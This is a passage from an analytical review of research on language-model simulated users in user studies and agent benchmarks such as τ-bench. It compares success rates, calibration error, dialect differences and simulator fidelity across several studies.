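Companies often run user studies to discover things they didn't know to ask about. Agnew and colleagues point out that a language model doesn't reflect changes in people's attitudes after it is trained, a problem they call value lock-in. A model trained before 2018, for example, would not have predicted how social media users' privacy concerns changed after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke that March. They consider this a practical obstacle that better models might overcome. But retraining helps only after people have expressed the new concern somewhere, and by then a company could have heard it from them.

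A simulated participant may be able to report a need that nobody has recorded, because models can infer things that no one has told them. In Park and colleagues' study, participants had stated or implied the answers to about 41% of the survey questions in their interviews. On the remaining questions, simulations based on the interviews were still about five points more accurate than those based on demographics. A simulated user could likewise guess a complaint about a new device before any real user makes it. But it would probably also invent complaints that no one will have, and the researcher would have to ask people to find out which are real.

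### Objections that accuracy can't answer

Better models and richer data could, in principle, fix simulated participants' inflated effects, lack of frustration and stereotyped answers. Agnew and colleagues argue that replacing human participants would be a problem even then.

Agnew and colleagues' first objection is that replacing people with simulations takes away their power. They want people who take part in developing a technology to have their interests represented and some influence over the result. Even if a simulation predicted every answer a person would give, that person would lose the chance to refuse, to question the purpose of the product, or to tell a journalist or regulator about something unethical. Agnew and colleagues find this especially troubling when researchers simulate marginalised groups in the name of diversity, because it excludes those groups again.

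This objection is strong when people are supposed to help decide what gets built, but weaker for an ordinary usability test, where someone paid to find a monitor within a budget has little say over the product. Agnew and colleagues also criticise such shallow participation, but people lose less when a simulation replaces it.

Consent partly addresses the objection. Park and colleagues' participants agreed to let researchers simulate them for academic purposes and can ask to have their data removed, but they have no say over which questions researchers ask their simulations. Agnew and colleagues suggest that people should help set the agenda for such projects and monitor whether the simulations represent them properly.

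Their second objection is that researchers understand participants partly by imagining themselves in the same position. When a person clicks on one of two website designs, a researcher takes the click as a preference because she would click for the same reason. She would have no grounds for counting an alien's click. Language models are less foreign than an alien because they learned from human writing, but Agnew and colleagues doubt that a researcher can put herself in a model's place.

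This objection seems less clearly a matter of principle. Researchers don't need to imagine what it is like to be a simulated participant to use its clicks as evidence, as long as those clicks have predicted people's clicks on similar pages. A barometer is useful for the same reason, because its readings have predicted the weather. The objection is much more serious when nobody has compared the simulation with people, or when the question is how something feels and there are no clicks to compare.

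### What each side would use them for

*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) argues that language models can complement participants but cannot replace them, and several of the researchers who build simulations would agree. The two sides differ less on particular uses than their titles suggest:

| Purpose of the study | Researchers who build simulations | Critics of replacing people |
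|---|---|---|
| Piloting a study | *UXAgent* is meant for this | Wang and colleagues accept that it may be worthwhile, with precautions |
| Finding faults in an interface | Dakuo Wang recommends it for early versions | Wang and colleagues find it easier to justify, but prefer varied personal profiles to demographic labels |
| Estimating the size of an effect | Park and colleagues require evidence that the simulations recover effects accurately | Agnew and colleagues warn of unsound conclusions |
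| Learning what people want | Dakuo Wang recommends real participants for judging satisfaction and trust | Agnew and colleagues want people involved from the start |

Some commercial products go further. *Six Fallacies* mentions a company that advertises user research "without the users". A middle course for estimating effects is to collect a smaller number of human answers and use them to correct the simulated ones.

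Even piloting carries a risk if developers use it to choose between designs as well as to improve the study. Suppose a company tries ten designs for a shopping assistant on simulated shoppers, then tests the two that did best on people. If the simulated shoppers overlooked an annoying feature in one of those two, people will probably notice it. But if the simulated shoppers rejected the design people would have liked best, the company can't discover the mistake from the later study, because that design wasn't included.

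## Do agents succeed as often with simulated users as with people?

The most direct way to check a simulated customer is to have people attempt the same tasks with the same agent and compare how often the agent succeeds. Researchers had rarely done this for agents that use tools, partly because it takes hundreds of paid participants. In 2026, two teams did it with τ-bench. Both concluded that simulated customers behave differently from people, but they disagree about whether simulation makes an agent look better than it is.

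### How τ-bench scores a conversation

In a τ-bench task such as Mei Davis's, the agent can take up to 30 actions, including its replies. It scores 1 if the final database is correct and its messages contain the information the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. The scoring script doesn't check the steps the agent took, so an agent that returned the bottle without asking Davis to confirm would score 1, even though this breaks the shop's policy. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 1 doesn't guarantee good service.

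This scoring works only if each instruction leads to a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues drafted each instruction, watched a GPT-4 Turbo agent attempt the task with a simulated customer, and reworded the instruction until they found no more ambiguity. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and rechecked the ones that the agent rarely or never completed. These checks would have removed the ambiguities that confuse language models, but different ones may confuse people.

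An agent can also pass a task once and fail it the next time. In the original tests, GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on average, but its chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts was about 25%. Even five attempts at a task give only a rough estimate of its difficulty.

### Eighteen tasks, four countries

Seshadri and colleagues began by changing only the model that played the customer. The agent was always GPT-4o, and each figure is the average of three runs of the 115 retail tasks:

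| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The agent's score varied by almost nine points depending on which model played the customer, so a developer comparing two published scores could think one agent was better when it only had an easier customer. Seshadri and colleagues note that newer models may have seen τ-bench during training, which makes it hard to say why Sonnet 4.5 was the easiest customer.

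They then replaced the simulated customer with people on 18 of the retail tasks. To choose the tasks, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They sorted the tasks into six levels by number of successes, from zero to five, and took three from each level. In one of the hardest tasks, the customer has just bought a 500 ml water bottle and wants to change it to a 1,000 ml one. The researchers removed names and personality traits from the instructions for both people and simulated customers.

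The participants lived in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each played the customer in four tasks. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age groups. Participants from the other countries were all aged 18 to 34. Most groups had about 40 people.

To compare the results, Seshadri and colleagues adapted a measure called *expected calibration error*:

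calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ and sᵢ are the agent's success rates with people and with simulated users at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of people's conversations at that level. Suppose an agent completes 20% of hard tasks and 80% of easy ones with simulated users, but 40% and 60% with people. If half the tasks are hard and half are easy, its average success rate is 50% with both groups, but the calibration error is 20 points. The formula counts only the size of each gap, so an overestimate at one level can't cancel an underestimate at another.

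GPT-4o succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with American participants, and the calibration error was 15.1 points. More than half of that error came from two of the six levels. GPT-4o succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with simulated customers, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of five simulated runs. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy.

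### Dialect, age and country

The results varied considerably between groups of people:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Standard American English, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
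| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| AAVE, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The agent succeeded 11.2 points less often with AAVE speakers than with speakers of Standard American English. The difference remained statistically significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at almost 19 points, although that group included only 22 AAVE speakers. Success did not differ significantly between countries.

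Both American groups wrote messages of about the same length and took about the same number of turns. But in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, GPT-4o chose the right kind of action and got the details wrong, such as exchanging an item for the wrong replacement, compared with 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English. Race and dialect always went together in this study, so we can't tell whether the agent misread the dialect or the groups differed in some other way.

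The calibration errors are harder to interpret than the success rates. Simulated customers averaged a success rate of exactly 50% on these tasks because the researchers picked three tasks from each level. The calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between that average and the average for real people, so its minimum was 10.6 points for AAVE speakers and 0.6 for speakers of Standard American English.

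Small groups also produce larger errors by chance. A group of 40 people has about 160 conversations, or 27 per level, so chance alone can easily shift the success rate at one level by 10 points. Gaps in opposite directions don't cancel, so this noise raises the calibration error on average. This is partly why the error for all speakers of Standard American English together (11.7) is below the average for the three age groups (12.9). A difference of two or three points between groups is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

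Seshadri and colleagues didn't report how well one group of people would predict another, but their dialect results allow a rough estimate. Using AAVE speakers to predict the results for Standard American English speakers would have given a calibration error of at least about 11.2 points. Simulated customers had an error of 11.7 for the Standard American English speakers, so by this measure they were about as good a substitute as AAVE speakers could have been.

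### How much of the error is chance?

The study's five runs per task are too few to measure a task's difficulty. If the agent completes a task 20% of the time, it will fail all five runs with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. So the tasks with no successes probably include some that the agent would occasionally complete in further runs of the same simulation. Similarly, the agent was probably lucky on some of the tasks with five successes. Extreme results tend to be followed by less extreme ones, which is called *regression to the mean*.

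A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the tasks' long-run success rates with simulated users are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Then tasks with k successes in five runs have an average long-run rate of (k + 1)/7:

| Successes in five runs | Success rate in those runs | Expected long-run rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 29% |
| 2 | 40% | 43% |
| 3 | 60% | 57% |
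| 4 | 80% | 71% |
| 5 | 100% | 86% |

The last two columns differ by about 9 points on average. So even a simulated user that perfectly matched people would have a calibration error of about 9 points, more than half of the 15.1 that Seshadri and colleagues found. This 9-point estimate would be lower if agents nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed on more of the tasks, and higher if we included the noise in the human results.

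On this assumption, chance explains almost half of the 31-point gap on the hardest tasks, but only 3 points of the 21-point gap on the tasks with three successes. The 21-point gap is therefore better evidence that simulated customers were too easy. But it comes from only three tasks, and chance in which tasks the researchers chose could move the average by about 10 points either way.

The same calculation casts doubt on a follow-up experiment. Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customers to use words such as "please" and "sorry" sparingly, then ran the 18 tasks again. Eleven tasks changed level, which they took as evidence that the prompt affects how hard tasks appear. But if success rates are spread evenly, repeating the five runs with the same prompt would also change the level of about 11 tasks.

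The researchers also gave the simulated customers typical names and home cities from each country. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants and rose by 8.6 for Kenyan ones. Because they re-sorted the tasks into levels each time, these changes may be noise too. Using one set of simulated runs to sort the tasks and a separate set to measure success would have avoided the problem.

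The difference between AAVE and Standard American English speakers survives this criticism, because it compares people with other people on the same tasks.

### All 165 tasks with 451 people

Zhou and colleagues, who calculated the human ceiling of 92.7 by comparing three batches of people, ran all 165 of the benchmark's tasks with GPT-5.2 as the agent. People played the customer three times in each task, for 495 conversations, and 31 language models played the same customers. Afterwards, the people answered a survey about the agent, and the models rated it too. *CUEing User Simulators* later reused 483 of the conversations with people to test a new simulator.

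The *User-Sim Index* combines six comparisons between simulated users and people:

| Part of the index | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Communication style | How long, varied and polite the messages are |
| Information pattern | How much detail the customer gives, and how early |
| Clarification | How often the customer expresses doubt, asks questions or pushes back |
| Error reaction | How often the customer gets annoyed, makes accusations or changes approach |
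| Outcome calibration | How often the agent succeeds at each level of difficulty |
| Evaluation | How the customer rates the agent afterwards |

The first four parts use the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, which is twice the smaller of two values divided by their sum, times 100. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained polite words, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 48. The score for each of these four parts is the average for several such behaviours. The score for outcome calibration is 100 × (1 − calibration error), and the score for evaluation is 100 × (1 − mean absolute error), with the ratings rescaled from 0 to 1. The index is the average of the six scores.

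The table shows the index and the calibration error for some of the simulators. An error of 0.10 is equal to 10 percentage points.

| Customer | User-Sim Index | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 92.7 | 0.081 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 76.0 | 0.119 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 0.172 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 0.096 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.1 | 0.339 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 0.081 |

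DeepSeek V3.1 had the highest index of the 31, but GPT-4o's calibration error was closer to the human figure, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was equal to it. With either of these two models as the simulated user, the agent's success rates differed from its rates with people about as much as its rates differed between two batches of people. Most of the gap between these models and the human index came from the other parts of the index. GPT-4o, for instance, scored 31.5 for communication style, compared with 87.4 for people. Outcome calibration makes up one sixth of the index, so the index could mislead a developer who only wants a realistic success rate.

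The ceiling may be slightly too high. People scored 97.4 for evaluation, which would require them to give almost identical ratings, as people rarely do. That score may come from comparing averages rather than individual ratings.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8% of the time. It succeeded less often with the four models fine-tuned to imitate people, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models were bad at following the instructions they were given as customers. UserLM-8b, for example, sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. A simulated customer that can't explain what it wants will lower an agent's score without making the test more realistic.

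### Customers who are too easy to serve

Zhou and colleagues argue that simulated customers put the agent in "easy mode". In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. A person gave their name and postcode when the agent asked, retyped their details after an error, and wasn't sure which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the customer, gave the same details in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

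Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had fewer than three words, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o expressed doubt in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people, even when its instructions were clear. It also changed its approach more than twice as often as people. People made more accusations than any of the simulators.

These differences can affect the outcome. In an airline task, the agent looked up the wrong reservation. The person said so bluntly and repeated it. When GPT-4o played the customer in the same task, the agent pointed out that a reservation didn't match the trip GPT-4o had described. GPT-4o apologised but still told the agent to add three bags to that reservation.

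Zhou and colleagues detected most of these behaviours by searching for words and patterns, so the percentages are rough. For example, a message counts as formal if it contains a long dash, and a sarcastic complaint may not count as a complaint. But Seshadri and colleagues found a similar difference in politeness, with polite words in 39.2% of simulated customers' messages and 19.9% of people's. Their simulated customers also asked questions roughly twice as often as people did.

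Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and decided who was to blame:

| Cause of the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

A developer who studied only the failures with simulated customers would mostly fix the agent's own errors, and might not see how often the agent fails to notice that a customer has misunderstood or left something out. Simulated customers are also at fault in a surprisingly large share of those failures. If that share is 40%, an agent's τ-bench score partly measures how well the language model playing the customer follows instructions.

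### When the customer and the script disagree

The models also rated the agent more generously than people did. Zhou and colleagues looked closely at GPT-5.1, whose ratings were about as accurate as the average simulator's. It overrated how human the agent seemed by 1.11 points on a three-point scale, and how willing people would be to use it again by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did. The gap in how human the agent seemed may have another cause, because participants' screens also showed the agent's intermediate steps, which some found wordy.

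People's judgments also often differed from the script's results. People considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the script had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as successes.

Zhou and colleagues see this as a weakness of automatic scoring, but the customers may also have been wrong. They couldn't see the database, so they might not have noticed a refund to the wrong card. And sometimes the agent should refuse. The survey let customers report that the agent had failed because of a policy and had explained this clearly. The script passed 81% of those conversations, so some of the 33% are correct refusals.

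A simulated customer with no calibration error would let a developer predict how often the agent leaves the database in the correct state, but not necessarily how often customers are satisfied.

### Why the two studies point in different directions

Zhou and colleagues found that most simulated customers inflate an agent's success rate, while Seshadri and colleagues found overestimates on some tasks and underestimates on others. The way Seshadri and colleagues selected tasks probably explains much of the difference. They chose tasks from every level of success with simulated customers, which makes errors in both directions almost certain, because an agent that never completes a task with simulated customers can't do worse with people, and one that always completes it can't do better. This selection also fixed the simulated average at 50%, so that figure can't be used to estimate the average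 for the whole benchmark.

In both studies, agents succeeded more often on average with simulated users than with people. GPT-4o succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% with Americans, and its success rates in the other three countries were also below 50%. Only its success rate with speakers of Standard American English matched its rate with simulated customers. The five-point gap is too small to be conclusive, since runs with altered prompts gave averages from 46.7% to 55.6%.

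The studies also used different agents and simulators. All the comparisons with people in Seshadri and colleagues' study used GPT-4o as the simulated customer, and Zhou and colleagues showed how much the choice of simulator affects results. As an agent, GPT-5.2 may also gain more from a cooperative customer than GPT-4o. If a stronger agent makes fewer mistakes of its own, unclear or missing information will cause a larger share of its failures.

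A developer who runs all of τ-bench with a general-purpose model as the customer is therefore better off assuming that the agent's success rate is inflated. The amount is hard to predict, since it can range from almost nothing to 14 points. Zhou and colleagues still consider such benchmarks useful for rapid development, as long as developers check them against people.

### Paid customers and faulty tasks

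People used only one agent in each study, so neither study can show whether simulated customers favour one agent over another. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test for five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the simulators ranked in largely the same order on the index. But they had to compare the results with those of people who had used GPT-5.2, so the repeated test provides little evidence about calibration for the new agent.

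The participants were also acting as customers, following an instruction sheet. If someone overlooks a request on the sheet, the agent fails the task. Real customers are less likely to forget why they contacted the shop, so the experiment itself may have caused some of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues blamed on people. The agent might do better with real customers for this reason, but they may also be angrier or give up sooner.

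Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to screen out conversations in which people had played their part carelessly. It agreed with one researcher on 43 of 51 conversations, and when it was wrong, it had usually rejected an acceptable one. Screening like this removes spam, but it may also remove people who were realistically vague or impatient, which would make the remaining participants look more like simulated users.

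Some of the tasks are also faulty. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failures and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the instructions, which they corrected. *ReIn* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors, still reported unreliable answer keys. It kept only 27 of the 50 airline tasks and 71 of the 115 retail tasks, but some of those it dropped were sound tasks that didn't suit its purpose, such as those in which the agent should hand the customer over to a person. *ARGUS* (2026) uses τ³-bench, a corrected version of τ²-bench, the benchmark's successor.

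These faults can distort the comparison in either direction. If the answer key is wrong, the agent will fail with both people and simulated customers, which makes the two look more similar than they are. If an instruction is ambiguous, a simulated customer may read it the same way every time while people read it in several ways. The resulting gap would then come more from the wording of the task than from how customers behave.

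## Does a more human-like simulator measure agents more accurately?

Among imperfect simulators, a more human-like one doesn't necessarily give a more accurate estimate of an agent's success rate. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer in τ-bench, the agent succeeded about as often as it did with real people, even though the simulator's overall resemblance to people was low.

### Two objectives

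In *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, Bernard and Balog set separate objectives for training and evaluation. For training, the simulated user should act as people do. A user's *policy*, π, determines what they do next at each point in a conversation. If π is real users' policy and π* is the simulated one, the objective is to

maximise sim(π*, π),

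where sim is some measure of similarity. For evaluation, the simulator should give the right score. In Zhang and Balog's notation, where M(S, U) is system S's performance with real users and U* stands for simulated ones, the objective is

|M(S, U) − M(S, U*)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest error the developer will tolerate.

The second objective is stricter than ranking agreement in that it also considers how far a simulator's scores are from those measured with people. Bernard and Balog give the example of two agents that score 0.1 and 0.2 with people. One simulator scores them at 0.05 and 0.8, and another at 0.15 and 0.25. Both rank the agents correctly, but the first simulator's score for the second agent is off by 0.6, while the second simulator is off by only 0.05 for each agent.

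A simulator with small errors can still rank agents in the wrong order. For example, two agents that score 0.50 and 0.55 with people could score 0.58 and 0.47 with a simulator whose error is at most 0.1 for each agent. The order is certain to be right only if the agents' scores with people differ by more than 0.2, twice the maximum error.

Bernard and Balog then tested whether simulators that did better on the first objective also did better on the second. They used five collections of recorded conversations, on subjects from bus timetables to online shopping. They reduced each user turn to a query or feedback, and each agent turn to a request for details or an answer. From each collection, they built an agent and a simulated user that chose actions at the recorded rates. They compared each agent's own users with the simulated users from the other four collections.

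The two measures of similarity were the Jensen–Shannon divergence between users' replies to each kind of agent turn and ROUGE-L, a score from research on automatic summaries. ROUGE-L depends on the longest series of actions that two conversations share in the same order. Kendall's τ between similarity and accuracy was negative in six of ten comparisons. For one agent, one simulator scored better than another on both similarity measures, but its error in the success rate was 0.80, compared with 0.20 for the other.

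This is weak evidence that the two objectives conflict. Four simulators can be ranked in 24 ways, and nine of those give a negative τ, so two unrelated rankings would have a negative τ 37.5% of the time. If the ten comparisons were independent, at least six would be negative by chance about one time in eight.

The success rates were also artificial. Most recordings didn't show whether the user had succeeded, so Bernard and Balog used a formula. It starts with the user's patience divided by the length of the conversation, then adds the user's inclination to be positive if the conversation ended with feedback, and 0.5 if the agent's last action was an answer. A total above zero counts as a success.

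The researchers assigned personalities to each group of users, and these determined the users' patience and inclination. For the "patient and positive" and "neutral" personalities, no part of the sum can be negative, so every conversation succeeds regardless of what happens in it. Bernard and Balog acknowledge that the weights are somewhat arbitrary. Their experiment shows that the two objectives can diverge, but it doesn't measure how often they do with real users.

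### Lifelike customers who fail at their tasks

*CUEing User Simulators* is better evidence because its success rates come from people. Kantharuban and Mueller took 483 conversations from the study with 451 participants, all between people and a GPT-5.2 agent. They then had simulated customers attempt the same tasks with the same agent. Some simulators received only the benchmark's usual instructions, and others also received a persona.

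Kantharuban and Mueller compared several ways of creating personas. PPol writes them with a program, which an automatic process revises to make the simulated customers more human and more varied. RealUserSim describes a person's habits based on a real conversation. Their own method, Calibrated User Embeddings (CUE), converts a recorded session into a list of 1,024 numbers. A second model turns those numbers into up to 15 written instructions about the person's behaviour and style, and the prompt also includes eight examples from similar sessions. In training, CUE learned from the differences between what people wrote and what language models would have written at the same point, not from the agent's successes or failures.

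The test of resemblance was whether Claude Sonnet 5 could pick out the human in pairs of conversations. The "gap" in the table is the Turing distance, which ranges from 0 (best) to 0.5 (worst). The error is the difference, in percentage points, between the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with people. Each persona came from the session that the simulator was meant to reproduce, except PPol's, which depended only on the task.

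| Persona | Llama 3.1 8B: gap | Error | GPT 5.4 Mini: gap | Error | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite: gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 21 | 0.44 | 9 | 0.38 | 21 |
| PPol | 0.18 | 45 | 0.09 | 22 | 0.17 | 34 |
| RealUserSim | 0.30 | 43 | 0.24 | 11 | 0.32 | 32 |
| CUE | 0.22 | 35 | 0.18 | 9 | 0.14 | 12 |

Adding a persona made the simulator seem more human in all nine combinations of persona and model, but it made the success rate less accurate in seven of them. With Llama, for example, the CUE persona increased the error by 14 points. With GPT 5.4 Mini, CUE made the customers much more lifelike without changing the error. Only CUE with Gemini improved both realism and accuracy, and it also matched the success or failure of individual conversations slightly better than Gemini did without a persona.

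The failures with GPT 5.4 Mini suggest why lifelike customers could give worse estimates:

| Customer | Agent's success rate | Failures caused by the customer | Success rate without failures caused by the customer or the test software |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 21% | 75% |
| No persona | 70% | 29% | 81% |
| PPol | 39% | 53% | 66% |
| RealUserSim | 50% | 65% | 74% |
| CUE | 70% | 31% | 81% |

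Without a persona, the simulated customers were too easy to serve. PPol and RealUserSim made them too difficult, largely because the customers made more mistakes. In one conversation from the study, a simulated customer approved a change and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never had a chance to make it. A judge of human likeness could easily overlook a mistake like this.

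When Kantharuban and Mueller left out failures that weren't the agent's fault, the agent's score with RealUserSim was within one point of its score with real people, closer than with CUE or with no persona. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because it leaves out different conversations for each simulator. But it suggests that RealUserSim's simulated customers may have tested the agent fairly realistically when they played their part correctly.

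The division of blame is also uncertain. GPT-5.6 Terra assigned it using categories that a researcher had revised over three batches of 100 failures. It attributed only 21% of people's failures to the people themselves, whereas Seshadri and colleagues attributed 62% to them. The two studies used different agents and mostly different tasks, but they probably also differed in what they counted as the customer's fault.

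"More human-like" can mean either harder to tell from real people or more like a particular person. With GPT 5.4 Mini, PPol's simulated customers were the hardest to tell from people, but they matched the particular person in only 12% of comparisons of personality, style and similar traits, compared with 28% for customers without a persona. PPol had no information about whom to imitate, and giving a customer someone else's habits can make it less like the intended person. That might not matter for estimating an average success rate. When RealUserSim used profiles of unrelated people, its error with GPT 5.4 Mini fell from 11 points to 5.

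Kantharuban and Mueller recommend measuring success rates directly instead of assuming that a lifelike simulator will get them right. They tested only one agent on these tasks, so their results can't show whether the less accurate simulators would also rank several agents incorrectly.

### Ranking nine agents

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared nine agents. They took 351 real sessions in which people had asked an agent to make things such as websites, games and logos, then had six simulators play these users with the nine agents. Three of the simulators were versions of the researchers' own, which uses a profile of each user, running on Claude Sonnet 5 and on OpenAI's Terra and Luna models. The others were the simulators from SimulatorArena and τ²-bench, and MIMESIS-9B, which had learned to imitate people from real conversations.

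To rank the agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled how the user reacted to each reply. An agent's satisfaction score was

(acceptances + stops − corrections − rejections) / all reactions,

where a stop is the end of a session. The researchers compared the resulting order with one based on real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent. The table gives their scores out of 100. The ranking score is half based on the order of the agents and half on the gaps between them. The other two scores are for fidelity to the population and to each individual user.

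| Simulator | Ranking | Population fidelity | Individual fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Profile-based, Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| Profile-based, Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Profile-based, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

SimulatorArena's simulator ranked nine agents with a Kendall's τ of 0.67 against the ranking from real users, which means it put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. The Sonnet 5 version had the most faithful population but a τ of only 0.44, with 26 pairs in the right order.

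A difference of four pairs is small. The simulators' τ values differ by 0.23, which is less than the standard deviation of about 0.27 around zero for τ between two unrelated rankings of nine agents. Based on a calculation from the totals, the simulators also reproduced the gaps between agents about equally well.

Across all six simulators, the ranking score had no consistent relationship with population fidelity. In the 14 pairs of simulators that differ on both scores, the simulator with higher population fidelity ranked agents better in 7 pairs and worse in 7. The simulator with higher individual fidelity ranked agents better in 10 pairs and worse in 4. Six simulators are too few to establish a pattern, particularly since they ran on different models.

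Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users, so the human side of the comparison also relied on a model. If it mistook a resigned "ok" for approval, it would probably do so with both groups, which would exaggerate their agreement. The formula also gives the agent no extra credit for correcting a rejected first version to the user's satisfaction. A user who rejects the first version and leaves contributes −1 + 1 = 0, and so does one who rejects it, asks for a correction, accepts the result and then leaves.

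Individual conversations show more clearly how a simulated user can affect a comparison of agents. In one case, a simulated user repeated a real person's request for a YouTube channel package that included a logo and a banner. One agent delivered image files, and another supplied only prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect", which hid a large difference between them.

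Other simulated users helped the agent too much. A gamer who wanted an app to display a gunsight had complained that it was "just like not updating". When the Terra version played the gamer, it told the agent which lines of code to fix. Across all sessions, its messages contained code about three and a half times as often as people's did. Such help could make a weak agent look better than it is, yet the Terra version had the highest score for individual fidelity.

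### Profiles that improved the ratings

The best evidence that imitation can help comes from Dou and colleagues. They had GPT-4o take the place of human users in conversations about maths problems and documents. GPT-4o then rated the assistants, and they compared its ratings with people's. In some runs, GPT-4o also had a profile of the person it replaced, which could include what a student understood, how a writer wanted a document to sound, and more than 25 traits of writing and interaction.

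| | Maths tutoring | Writing documents |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's ratings, no profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with people's ratings, best profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Correlation when GPT-4o rated the real conversations | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Words per message, no profile | 89.5 | 123.9 |
| Words per message, best profile | 23.5 | 58.2 |
| Words per message, people | 15.5 | 32.6 |

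The third row is roughly the best a simulated user could do with GPT-4o as the rater. Profiles closed 0.16 of the 0.22 gap between the simulator and that limit in tutoring, and 0.15 of the 0.34 gap in document writing.

Some traits mattered much more than others. In tutoring, the best profile described only how the student interacted, such as how much they wrote, whether they asked for clarification and how they gave feedback. In document writing, the best profile also included the person's preferences and writing style. Writing style alone made little difference in either task. Dou and colleagues suggest that current models handle superficial differences in wording well.

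Matching the length of people's messages improved the more detailed profiles in tutoring, where a tutor can learn little from a short reply about what the student has understood. In document writing, a length limit cut messages to 30.5 words, almost the same as people's, but usually had little effect on the ratings. The best simulator for that task wrote nearly twice as much as people.

The improvement from profiles may be misleading, because GPT-4o built each profile from the same conversation whose rating the simulator had to reproduce, and the simulator talked to the same assistant. Suppose a weak tutor exasperated a student. The profile might record that the student often complains, so the simulated student would complain to the same tutor and lower its rating. The correlation would rise even if the simulator couldn't predict how that student would react to a better tutor. Zhou, Hsu and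 colleagues deliberately created a fault of this kind when testing validation methods.

The document results also depend heavily on two weak assistants. People gave similar ratings to all the assistants except the two Phi-3 models, so a simulator could get a fairly good correlation mainly by rating those two lower.

Kantharuban and Mueller later tried CUE on the same writing tasks. With GPT 5.4 Mini, RealUserSim and CUE had nearly the same error in rating the conversations, at 1.39 and 1.33 points out of 10. Both were within the human range, since two people doing the same task differed by between 0.87 and 1.50 points. A developer who checked only the conversations would have missed a larger difference in the finished documents, whose quality was off by 5.80 points with RealUserSim and 2.21 with CUE, compared with at most 1.48 between people.

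### When resemblance matters

These results are easier to explain if we divide users by one kind of behaviour at a time. Suppose a share P(b) of people behave in way b, and the agent succeeds with a share S(b) of them. Its overall success rate is the sum of P(b) × S(b) over all the ways people behave. If simulated users behave in way b at rate P*(b), and the agent does equally well with real and simulated users who behave alike, the error is

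Σ (P*(b) − P(b)) × S(b).

A simulator can be far too polite without affecting the result if the agent succeeds with 75% of polite customers and 75% of rude ones. But the share of vague customers does affect the result if the agent succeeds with 90% of customers who explain themselves clearly and 60% of those who are vague. If half of real customers are vague, the agent succeeds with 75% of real customers. If only 10% of simulated customers are vague, it succeeds with 87% of simulated customers, so making more of them vague would improve the estimate.

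Errors can also cancel out. Suppose these simulated customers forget one of their requests in 15% of conversations, and the agent fails each time. Its success rate falls to 0.85 × 87%, or about 74%, which is close to the 75% it achieves with real people. If a developer then makes the customers as vague as people, the rate drops to 0.85 × 75%, or about 64%. The customers are more human-like, but the error has grown from 1 point to 11. The personas in Kantharuban and Mueller's study may have had a similar effect, although they also seem to have made the customers more forgetful or confused.

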